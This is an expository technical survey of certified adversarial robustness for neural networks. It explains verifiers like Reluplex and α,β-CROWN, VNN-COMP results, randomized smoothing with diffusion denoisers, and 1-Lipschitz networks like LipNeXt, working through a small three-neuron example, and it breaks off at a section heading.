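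One can also verify two copies of a network side by side to check whether any two inputs within a distance δ of each other have outputs more than ε apart. A proof that no such pair exists gives an upper bound of ε on the modulus of continuity at δ, which sampled pairs cannot provide. The check doubles the number of neurons and has to cover all inputs at once, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

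### How Reluplex searches, and why the problem is hard

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, can solve the problem for any one on/off pattern. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one.

Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for the ReLU's input and one for its output, and temporarily lets their values violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations one at a time, as the simplex method does with variables outside their bounds. If it has to correct the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into a case where the neuron is on and a case where it is off. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every variable, which often shows that a neuron can only be on or only be off. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex often needed to split on only about 10 percent of the neurons.

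The worst case remains bad. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can break a linear rule is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since one only has to run the network on it. To show that finding one is hard in general, they translated a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false statements with "or", and the question is whether all the clauses can be true together. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one neuron can evaluate a clause:

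y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

A clause's result is 0 if all three of its statements are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds the results of its n clauses, so its output reaches n only if an assignment makes every clause true. Additional neurons force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

### Interval bounds

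Bounding every neuron without searching takes less computation. Interval bounds start from the smallest and largest value of each input and compute, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take. This makes them sound, meaning they never certify an input that is not robust. They are not complete, because they may find neither a proof nor a counterexample, whereas a complete method always finds one or the other given enough time.

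In the three-neuron network, a radius of 0.6 around x = 0.2 covers inputs from −0.4 to 0.8. The first neuron's output then lies between 0 and 0.8 and the second's between 0 and 0.4, while the third neuron is off. The lowest score that these ranges allow is

1 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2,

so interval bounds cannot rule out a change of class. The true lowest score is 0.2, at x = 0.8. The bound is too low because it combines the largest outputs of both neurons, which would require x to be 0.8 and −0.4 at the same time.

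For a radius r between 0.2 and 1.8, the interval bound on the score is 1 − 2r. It certifies every radius below 0.5, which is more than the 0.2 given by the exact global Lipschitz constant but less than the true distance of 0.8. In a deep network, each layer adds to the error because computing interval bounds ignores how the neurons depend on one another.

### Linear relaxation and CROWN

A linear relaxation keeps some of that dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. If a ReLU's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, then

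αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. Neurons that are always on or always off need no approximation.

At radius 0.6, the upper lines for the first two neurons are (2/3)(x + 0.4) and (1/3)(0.8 − x). Both lines still contain x, so their slopes partly cancel when one adds them:

f(x) ≥ 1 − (2/3)(x + 0.4) − (1/3)(0.8 − x) = 0.467 − x/3.

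On the interval from −0.4 to 0.8, the right-hand side is lowest at x = 0.8, where it equals 0.2, the true minimum. The same calculation gives 0.8 − r for any radius r from 0.2 to 1.8, so the relaxation certifies every radius below 0.8.

CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies this idea to deep networks. It starts at the score and works backwards, replacing each layer's neurons with their lines until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear lower bound c·x + d on the score. Over an L-infinity ball of radius ε around x₀, its minimum is

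c·x₀ + d − ε‖c‖₁,

where ‖c‖₁ is the L1 norm of c. CROWN first needs each neuron's range, which it can find by the same backward calculation.

The lower slope α affects the result whenever a bound depends on a neuron's smallest output. Suppose the starting point is x = 3, where the score is −5, and the aim is to prove that the score stays negative within a radius of 1.5. The third neuron's input then ranges from −0.5 to 2.5. A common rule sets α = 1 when the range extends further above zero than below. Here the rule gives the score an upper bound of 7 − 4x, which is 1 at x = 1.5, so the proof fails. With α = 0, the upper bound is 1 − x, which never exceeds −0.5 within this radius, so the proof succeeds. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient steps to find good slopes.

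### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, which can compute exact Lipschitz constants, also helps a verifier whose bounds are too loose. The interval bounds succeed at radius 0.6 once the verifier splits on whether the first neuron is on or off. If it is on, x lies between 0 and 0.8, the second neuron is off and the score is at least 0.2. If it is off, x lies between −0.4 and 0 and the score is at least 0.6. These cases cover the whole ball, so the score is at least 0.2 throughout.

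In a deep network, a split usually restricts a hidden neuron rather than an input, and a linear bound written in terms of the inputs would ignore the restriction. β-CROWN brings it in with a multiplier. In the case where a neuron's input z is at least zero, the score is at least

score − βz

for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on this expression is also a lower bound on the score. The verifier chooses the multipliers, like the slopes, to make the bound as tight as it can. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports speeds up to a thousand times higher than branch and bound with a general linear-programming solver. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors can do for many cases at once.

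The α,β-CROWN verifier combines these methods. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes a recent addition that removes parts of the input region where the bounds already rule out a counterexample. At a radius of 0.9 around x = 0.2, the linear bound on the three-neuron network is 0.144 − 0.222x, which is positive for x below 0.65, so only the inputs from 0.65 to 1.1 still need checking. No neuron switches in that range, and the score is exactly 1 − x, which is negative beyond x = 1. The verifier can therefore return a counterexample without splitting. On networks that help prove the stability of control systems, clipping reduced the size of the problem and the running time by more than half.

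### Semidefinite relaxations

Linear relaxations that treat neurons separately cannot always give the exact answer, however well one chooses the lines. Semidefinite relaxations, which belong to the same family of optimisation problems as LipSDP, describe products of neurons' values as well. The output a of a ReLU with input z is fully determined by

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a(a − z) = 0.

To handle the products, one collects the number 1, the inputs and all the neurons' outputs in a vector v and forms the matrix V = vvᵀ, whose entries are all the pairwise products. The conditions are then linear in V. The relaxation replaces the difficult requirement, that V come from a single vector, with the weaker one that V be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues), so it also allows matrices that no input could produce.

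For the three-neuron network at radius 0.6, this relaxation gives a lowest score of about 0.146, which is enough for a certificate but below the true lowest score of 0.2. The matrix allows the third neuron an average output of about 0.04, although the neuron is off everywhere in the ball. Adding the neuron's known range to the relaxation removes the error.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, use a tighter version, the doubly non-negative relaxation. It writes each ReLU input as z = p − n, where p and n are its positive and negative parts. Both are at least zero and their product is zero. The relaxation then also requires every entry of the matrix to be non-negative. In the example, let s = 0.8 − x, which cannot be negative inside the ball. The third neuron's parts satisfy n = p + 1.2 + s. Multiplying by p gives

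0 = p² + 1.2p + sp.

None of the terms on the right can be negative, so p must be zero. This argument holds in the relaxation because the products are kept as non-negative matrix entries, and the relaxation gives exactly 0.2 without a separate calculation of the neuron's range.

If the matrix also had to be the product of a non-negative matrix and its transpose, the answer would always be exact, but solving that problem is NP-hard. The bounds on the lowest score are therefore in the order

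exact minimum ≥ doubly non-negative bound ≥ semidefinite bound.

Standard solvers are slow on large networks because the number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the time for each step grows with the cube. Zhang and colleagues replace the matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. The resulting problem is much faster to solve but no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum above the global one, which would be unsound to use as a lower bound. They therefore add a test that can confirm a global minimum. Across 100 ReLU networks, their bounds matched the exact answer in 95 percent of cases, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to network size.

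For larger networks, linear bounds with branching have so far been more practical. *Beta-CROWN* reports higher certified accuracy than earlier semidefinite verifiers in about a thousandth of the time.

### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest edition, held in Lisbon in July 2026. The organisers again ran every tool on standard hardware, and *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced procedures similar to those of previous years.

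*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, plus 9 extended benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted for. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got nothing for leaving a problem undecided. The best tool on each benchmark then received 100 points, and the others received points in proportion.

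The organisers scored the results in two ways because rounding made some counterexamples work on one machine and fail on another. Under strict scoring, a counterexample counted only if it broke the property on the organisers' machine. Under tolerant scoring, it also counted if it missed by up to a millionth. The table covers the regular benchmarks.

| Tool | Strict score | Wrong answers, strict | Tolerant score | Wrong answers, tolerant |
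|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN has won every edition from 2021 to 2025. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on its approach of linear bounds and branching on graphics processors.

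Progress since Reluplex is easiest to see on ACAS Xu. With a limit of 116 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 problems, including the ones on which Reluplex had timed out. Part of this gain comes from faster hardware. The software company MathWorks has included a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, since release R2026a.

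### Wrong proofs and undecided problems

Some of the wrong answers come from tools that do not attempt a full proof. SobolBox samples inputs, refines the most extreme ones and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. On a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification problems, SobolBox reported 795 properties as proved, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080. Those two counts add up to 362 more than the number of problems, so at least 362 of the properties SobolBox reported as proved have counterexamples.

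On a benchmark of 200 CIFAR-100 problems, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 problems received both answers. NNV ranked first on this benchmark under strict scoring, which counted none of its proofs as wrong, but scored zero under tolerant scoring, which counted 19 as wrong. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflicting answers.

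Verifiers also earned points for wrong answers under strict scoring on SoundnessBench, a set of 50 problems, each with a counterexample that the designers had hidden from standard attacks. CORA reported proofs for 18 of these problems and NeuralSAT for 12, and all 30 must be wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had proposed the benchmark. A verifier's proof is thus only as reliable as the program that produced it, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

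The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for this network, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN left undecided 37.5 percent of the problems, which allowed every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 1/255. It also left 35.5 percent of the CIFAR-100 problems and 12.5 percent of the TinyImageNet problems undecided within their 100-second limits.

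These percentages do not measure how robust the networks are, because the benchmark designers had removed images that a simple method could certify and, for the transformers, also images on which an attack succeeded. Undecided problems are also weak evidence of how robust a network is. For example, the competition's ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network to compute the same function with more neurons that can switch on or off. This makes verification take longer but leaves every adversarial distance unchanged.

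### Certified training

Training can also make a network easier to verify. Certified training computes bounds on the scores for a ball around each training image and uses the worst case they allow in the training loss. The network then learns weights for which the bounds are tight and the worst case still gives the right class. Interval bounds are popular for this because they take little more computation than running the network twice. Training the network to satisfy the bounds reduces its accuracy somewhat.

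Many recent methods combine the worst case from interval bounds, which is too pessimistic, with the worst case that an attack finds, which is too optimistic. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) uses such a combination and reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of about 63 percent for L-infinity perturbations of up to 2/255 and 35 percent for up to 8/255. The network for 8/255 was only about 53 percent accurate on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which comes with no proof, reached 74 percent against AutoAttack at 8/255. Part of this gap comes from requiring a proof, but their network was also far larger and used much more data.

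### Does a norm ball describe an attacker?

Most of these certificates cover a norm ball, the set of inputs within some distance of the original in a given norm. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that this seldom matches a real threat, because attackers rarely have to start from a given image or keep their changes too small to see. A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't rule out attacks such as covering a stop sign or knocking it over so that a car misses it, or trying different forbidden pictures until a filter lets one through.

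A common reply is that robustness within a norm ball is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a network that fails inside a small ball is not secure. But a network that meets the requirement may still be insecure. The requirement can also be wrong if the ball is large enough to contain images of another class, as with the altered MNIST digits that people relabelled.

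Another reply is that the methods do not depend on norm balls. A verifier takes a set of inputs and a property of the output, and the ACAS Xu rules do not involve small perturbations. The 2025 competition included networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, with rules for whether the estimate must rise or fall when a measurement changes. It also included networks that predict power grid settings, where the task was to bound how far a prediction could violate physical limits.

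Verifiers can also handle changes such as shearing or rotation. One way is to put a second network in front of the classifier to turn a few numbers, such as the amount of shear, into an altered image. The verifier then bounds the combined network over a range of those numbers. In the competition, three tools solved all 72 problems on sheared MNIST digits, proving 65 and finding counterexamples to 7. The proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, so how far they apply to real shearing depends on how well that network imitates it.

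The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed 3D scan of a room to calculate the range of brightness each pixel can take as the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements were only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. The benchmark also lets each pixel vary independently within its range, so the proofs cover many images that no camera position would produce. Larger movements widen the ranges, which makes the properties harder to prove and more likely to fail on an image that could never occur.

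## Randomized smoothing on ImageNet: certificates from noisy votes

Verifiers and Lipschitz bounds work from a network's weights, so both become harder to apply as networks grow. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common answer, and certifies the new classifier that results, without analysing the weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, applied it to full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other kind of certified defence could then handle.

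### The smoothed classifier

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. Add to every entry of the input an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give for the noisy input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + noise) = c).

The three-neuron network gives the positive class between −1 and 1. With x = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the noisy input stays in that interval with probability Φ(1.6) − Φ(−2.4) = 0.937, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 1, the probability is 0.673. Both probabilities are above one half, so the smoothed classifier also gives the positive class at 0.2.

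The two classifiers can disagree elsewhere. With σ = 1, the smoothed answer changes at x = 0.933 instead of 1, so at 0.95 the network's answer is positive and the smoothed answer is negative. With σ above 1.48, the noisy input lands outside the interval more than half the time from any starting point, so the smoothed answer is never positive. This also happens with real classifiers. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites work showing that smoothing shrinks decision regions and reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others.

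A certificate for g therefore does not apply to f. Getting the guarantee requires using g, which means running the network many times for each prediction.

### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer everywhere within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, is called the probit. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and about 2 at 0.977.

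The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the known probabilities. Suppose there are two classes. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, which makes points far along δ more likely and points far in the opposite direction less likely. The top class loses most if it occupies exactly the points that become relatively least likely, which are those on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.) For that region to have probability p_A, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. The move brings the input closer to it by ‖δ‖, so the top class's probability falls to

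Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This probability is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the value of R when p_B = 1 − p_A. With more classes, the runner-up lies beyond a second flat boundary in the worst case. The runner-up's probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and R is the distance at which the two classes' probabilities are equal.

For the three-neuron network at x = 0.2, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.530 = 0.765 with σ = 0.5 and 0.448 with σ = 1. The smoothed classifiers' true distances to the decision boundary are 0.800 and 0.733. The second certificate is looser because much of the noise that leaves the interval does so through −1, but the certificate must hold even if the whole negative region is on the other side.

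No formula that uses only these probabilities can give a larger radius, because beyond R there is always some base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed answer changes. For a two-class linear classifier, g equals f and R is the exact distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, R can be far too small. With σ = 2, the smoothed three-neuron network gives the negative class everywhere, so no perturbation changes its answer, but R at 0.2 is only 0.605.

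### The radius as a Lipschitz bound

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. They proved that if one averages any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise, the probit of the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Each class's probability under noise is such an average.

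With two classes, the probit of p_A is a score that is zero at the decision boundary and has Lipschitz constant L = 1/σ, so the basic certificate |score|/L gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more classes, a perturbation δ can lower the top class's probit by up to ‖δ‖/σ and raise another class's by the same amount. The gap between them can therefore shrink by 2‖δ‖/σ, which is why the certificate divides by 2.

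The constant depends only on the noise, so the three-neuron network's steep region beyond x = 2, which ruined the global Lipschitz certificate, has no effect here. Using the probit allows larger certified radii. Salman and colleagues also bounded the constant of the probability itself, by √(2/π)/σ. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a certificate based on that bound could never exceed 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote.

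### Estimating the vote

For a large network nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from the count. The bound is wrong (too high) with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
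4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the winning class's share of the votes in the first sample is likely to overstate its true probability. For the runner-up's probability, the algorithm uses the largest possible value, which is one minus the lower bound for the top class. This weakens the certificate only slightly, since a single rival usually gets most of the remaining votes.

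The failure probability α = 0.001 bounds the chance that the random noise draws for one image produce a false certificate, not the fraction of perturbations that succeed. Among 500 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, and correcting the certified accuracy for them made a negligible difference.

The number of samples also limits the radius. If all n votes agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. The limit is 3.20σ with 10,000 votes and 2.46σ with 1,000. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes.

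Choosing σ is therefore a compromise, as the three-neuron network at x = 0.2 shows. The fourth column assumes that the share of positive votes equals its expected value.

| σ | Probability of the positive class | Radius from the exact probability | Radius from 100,000 votes | True distance for the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.800 | 0.38 | 0.800 |
| 0.25 | 0.9993 | 0.800 | 0.77 | 0.800 |
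| 0.5 | 0.937 | 0.765 | 0.76 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.448 | 0.44 | 0.733 |

With σ = 0.1 the vote is unanimous, but the sampling limit halves the radius. With σ = 1 the vote is split.

Prediction alone takes fewer noisy copies than certification. With 100 copies of each ImageNet image, the smoothed classifier was right on 65 percent of images and abstained on 12 percent because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause abstentions with a perturbation just inside the certified radius. The perturbation may leave the top class's probability barely above one half, so the true smoothed prediction stays the same but the sampled vote often ends in an abstention.

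### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, as the base classifier and trained it on images with the same level of noise. An ordinary network does badly on such images because it wasn't trained on any like them. On an ImageNet image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 length of about 97, nearly 200 times the smallest radius in the table below, but its component along the direction of a perturbation is typically only about 0.25.

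The table shows the percentage of test images certified at each L2 radius. The last row gives results for the method in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). The middle row gives the best earlier result at each radius from that paper's comparison.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
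| Best result before diffusion denoising | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

An L2 radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 entries by 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

Each entry in a row uses the best of several noise levels, so no single classifier achieves the whole row. In Cohen and colleagues' results, σ = 0.25 was best at radius 0.5 and gave 67 percent accuracy on unaltered images. Certifying radii of 2 and 3 required σ = 1, which lowered that accuracy to 44 percent.

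The first improvements came from better training, which required no new proof because the theorem covers any base classifier. Salman and colleagues used adversarial training with attacks on the smoothed classifier. Their attack averages the class probabilities over several noisy copies of the input and searches for a perturbation that lowers the average for the true class. This raised certified accuracy from 49 to 56 percent at radius 0.5 and from 19 to 28 percent at radius 2. Attacking only the base network during training gave noticeably smaller certificates.

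### Denoising with a diffusion model

A denoiser can also remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image. The same theorem applies, with the denoiser and classifier together as the base classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this idea with denoisers trained for the purpose, but certified only 33 percent of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. In training, the model sees images of the form

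√a × image + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a depends on the step t of a fixed schedule. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so one has to find the step at which (1 − a)/a = σ² and multiply the noisy image by √a. The model then estimates the clean image, and the classifier labels the estimate. Neither network needs further training.

A diffusion model normally generates an image over hundreds of steps, but Carlini and colleagues used only one. The full random process adds realistic detail that wasn't in the original, and the classifier then recognises the wrong object. The single-step estimate is blurry but mostly faithful. On CIFAR-10, a deterministic sampler with 35 evaluations of the model did better. At σ = 1 it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8 to 53.8 percent, but required far more computation for each vote.

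Training on many noise levels improved accuracy at each individual level. A CIFAR-10 model trained only on σ = 0.5 reached 60.1 percent accuracy at that level, while the standard model, trained on the full range, reached 72.3 percent.

Some of the ImageNet gain comes from model size and extra data. The denoiser had 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, and the classifier had trained on extra images. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of these advantages on CIFAR-10 with a smaller classifier trained without extra data. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for the best earlier method without extra data. More training on denoised images raised this classifier's accuracy to 63.8 percent.

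Carlini and colleagues describe their ImageNet results as the best up to radius 2, but in their own comparison an earlier method does slightly better at radii 1.5 and 2, and much better at 3. They suspect that the denoiser adds content that wasn't in the original image when the noise is strong. The number of votes may also contribute to the gap. They used 10,000 per ImageNet image, so with σ = 1 and α = 0.001, certifying a radius of 3 allows only three dissenting votes, whereas 100,000 votes would allow about a hundred.

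*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the denoiser from a text-to-image system. It reports that a ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 5.2 to 57.0 percent at radius 0.5, and from 1.0 to 47.8 percent at radius 1. These appear to be accuracies under attack, which are upper bounds, so they don't belong in the table of certificates.

### Why L-infinity is harder

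An L2 radius of R also covers L-infinity perturbations, but only up to R/√d, where d is the number of entries in the image. On ImageNet, √d is 388. Salman and colleagues used this conversion to certify 38.2 percent of ImageNet images against L-infinity perturbations of 1/255. The usual test size of 8/255 would need an L2 radius of 12.2, more than three times what 100,000 unanimous votes can certify with σ = 1.

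On CIFAR-10, where √d is only 55, the conversion is more competitive. Their best network certified 68.2 percent at 2/255, compared with about 63 percent for the certified training of De Palma and colleagues. At 8/255, De Palma's method certified about 35 percent and their networks about 25 percent.

Two papers from 2020 show that changing the type of noise can't help much for L-infinity in high dimensions, although Cohen and colleagues had hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. Consider a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the entries. Independent noise changes the sum by about σ√d, because positive and negative values mostly cancel. An attacker who adds ε to every entry changes it by εd, which matches the effect of the noise once ε reaches σ/√d. A certificate based only on class probabilities must hold for every base classifier with those probabilities, including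 this one.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, turned this argument into a theorem about noise that is independent and identically distributed across entries. For any L_p norm with p above 2, which includes L-infinity as the limit, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as

1/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

Gaussian noise with the simple conversion already achieves this rate. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the shape of the noise at a fixed σ also had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy.

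Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. Suppose the certificate must hold at L-infinity radius ε whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than m in probability. They proved that the average noise variance per entry is then at least

ε² d (1 − m) / (800 m²).

For ε = 8/255, an ImageNet-sized image and m = 0.5, this requires a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise would need about 18. The theorem therefore does not rule out better noise than Gaussian at this image size, but the required standard deviation grows with the number of pixels.

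Higher resolution doesn't increase the certified L-infinity radius. Cohen and colleagues showed that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise and twice the L2 radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But the L-infinity radius is the L2 radius divided by √d, and √d doubles as well.

The L1 norm has no such penalty. Kumar and colleagues' limit for noise drawn uniformly between −b and b is 2b/d^(1 − 1/p), which is 2b for L1. Uniform noise also works well for L1 in practice. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) quotes a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 59.4 percent at L1 radius 1 for the uniform noise of Yang and colleagues (2020), against 38.8 percent for the best earlier method with Laplace noise.

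The limits for L-infinity apply to certificates that treat the network as a black box, so a certificate that uses some knowledge of the network's structure might avoid them. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy* lists a 2022 method by Schuchardt and Günnemann that uses such knowledge. Other researchers have certified robustness to different kinds of change, such as rotations, edits to a text or a shift of the whole data distribution.

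### Computing cost

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify one ImageNet image. At that speed, the full validation set of 50,000 images would have taken about 64 days. They tested every hundredth image instead.

Later systems are more accurate but take longer to compute each vote. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' system processed 825 images a second on a newer card, so 100,000 votes take two minutes, compared with 15 seconds for Cohen and colleagues. On ImageNet, they report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. A certificate with 10,000 votes would take about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or more than four hours if it is the time for each image.

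Input-Specific Sampling, a method from 2022, saves time by varying the number of votes from image to image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* calculates the effect of the noise by approximating the network as linear around the input. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy with Laplace noise is 76.1 percent at L1 radius 3, where the best earlier Laplace result was 10.2 percent. A gap that large calls for caution, because the radius formula needs a true lower bound on p_A, and a probability calculated from a linear approximation provides one only if the method also bounds the approximation's error.

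Brau and colleagues regard the heavy computation and the probabilistic guarantee as the two main obstacles to using smoothing in practice. Networks built with a known Lipschitz constant avoid both because they give a deterministic certificate after a single run. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to ImageNet in *LipNeXt*.

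## LipNeXt: networks built with a known Lipschitz constant

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was so large for AlexNet that the certificates were useless. One remedy is to design every layer so that its constant is at most 1. The product is then at most 1 at any depth, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. Its certified radius in L2 is the margin divided by √2 or, with two classes, the absolute value of the score. A single run of the network gives the margin, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

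The layers must not shrink their inputs too much either. If each of 32 layers shrinks some direction by 10 percent, only about 3 percent of a change in that direction reaches the output, which reduces the margins. Shrinking also weakens the gradients during training. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies 1-Lipschitz layers to object detection, gives this as its reason for keeping all of a layer's stretching factors close to 1.

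Most designs therefore use orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Because it stretches all directions equally, the product bound for consecutive linear layers avoids the looseness that misalignment between layers causes in ordinary networks.

### Three ways to impose the constraint

The first way is to add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

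(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. Brau and colleagues trace this approach to the Parseval networks of 2017. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty changes each stretching factor s to s(3 − s²)/2. A factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. But training also keeps changing W to reduce the classification loss, and there is time for only a few corrective steps in between, so W ends up close to orthogonal rather than exactly orthogonal. LiResNet, one of the main predecessors of LipNeXt, uses a different penalty. It estimates the constant of each block of layers during training and penalises their product.

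The second way, parameterization, computes W from unconstrained numbers θ with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix, for example

W = exp(θ − θᵀ).

Here exp is the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. For a 2-by-2 matrix, θ − θᵀ has one free number, and W is a rotation by that angle. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ, but each step requires computing the exponential and differentiating through it for every layer.

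Convolutions make this harder. A convolution applies the same small grid of weights, its kernel, at every position in an image, and the equivalent matrix is enormous. BRONet (2025) splits this matrix into many small ones by working with the image's frequencies, but this requires Fourier transforms and complex numbers in every layer. AOL (2022) only rescales the weights enough to keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1, though Hu and colleagues note that its layers still become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

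The third way starts from an orthogonal matrix and changes the optimiser so that every step leads to another one. If G is the gradient of the loss and η the learning rate, the update is

W ← W exp(−η (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2).

LipNeXt updates an orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by the exponential of a matrix that equals minus its own transpose. This exponential is a rotation, so the product is also orthogonal. Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels, but LipNeXt doesn't need one because it has no convolutions.

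### Activations that preserve length

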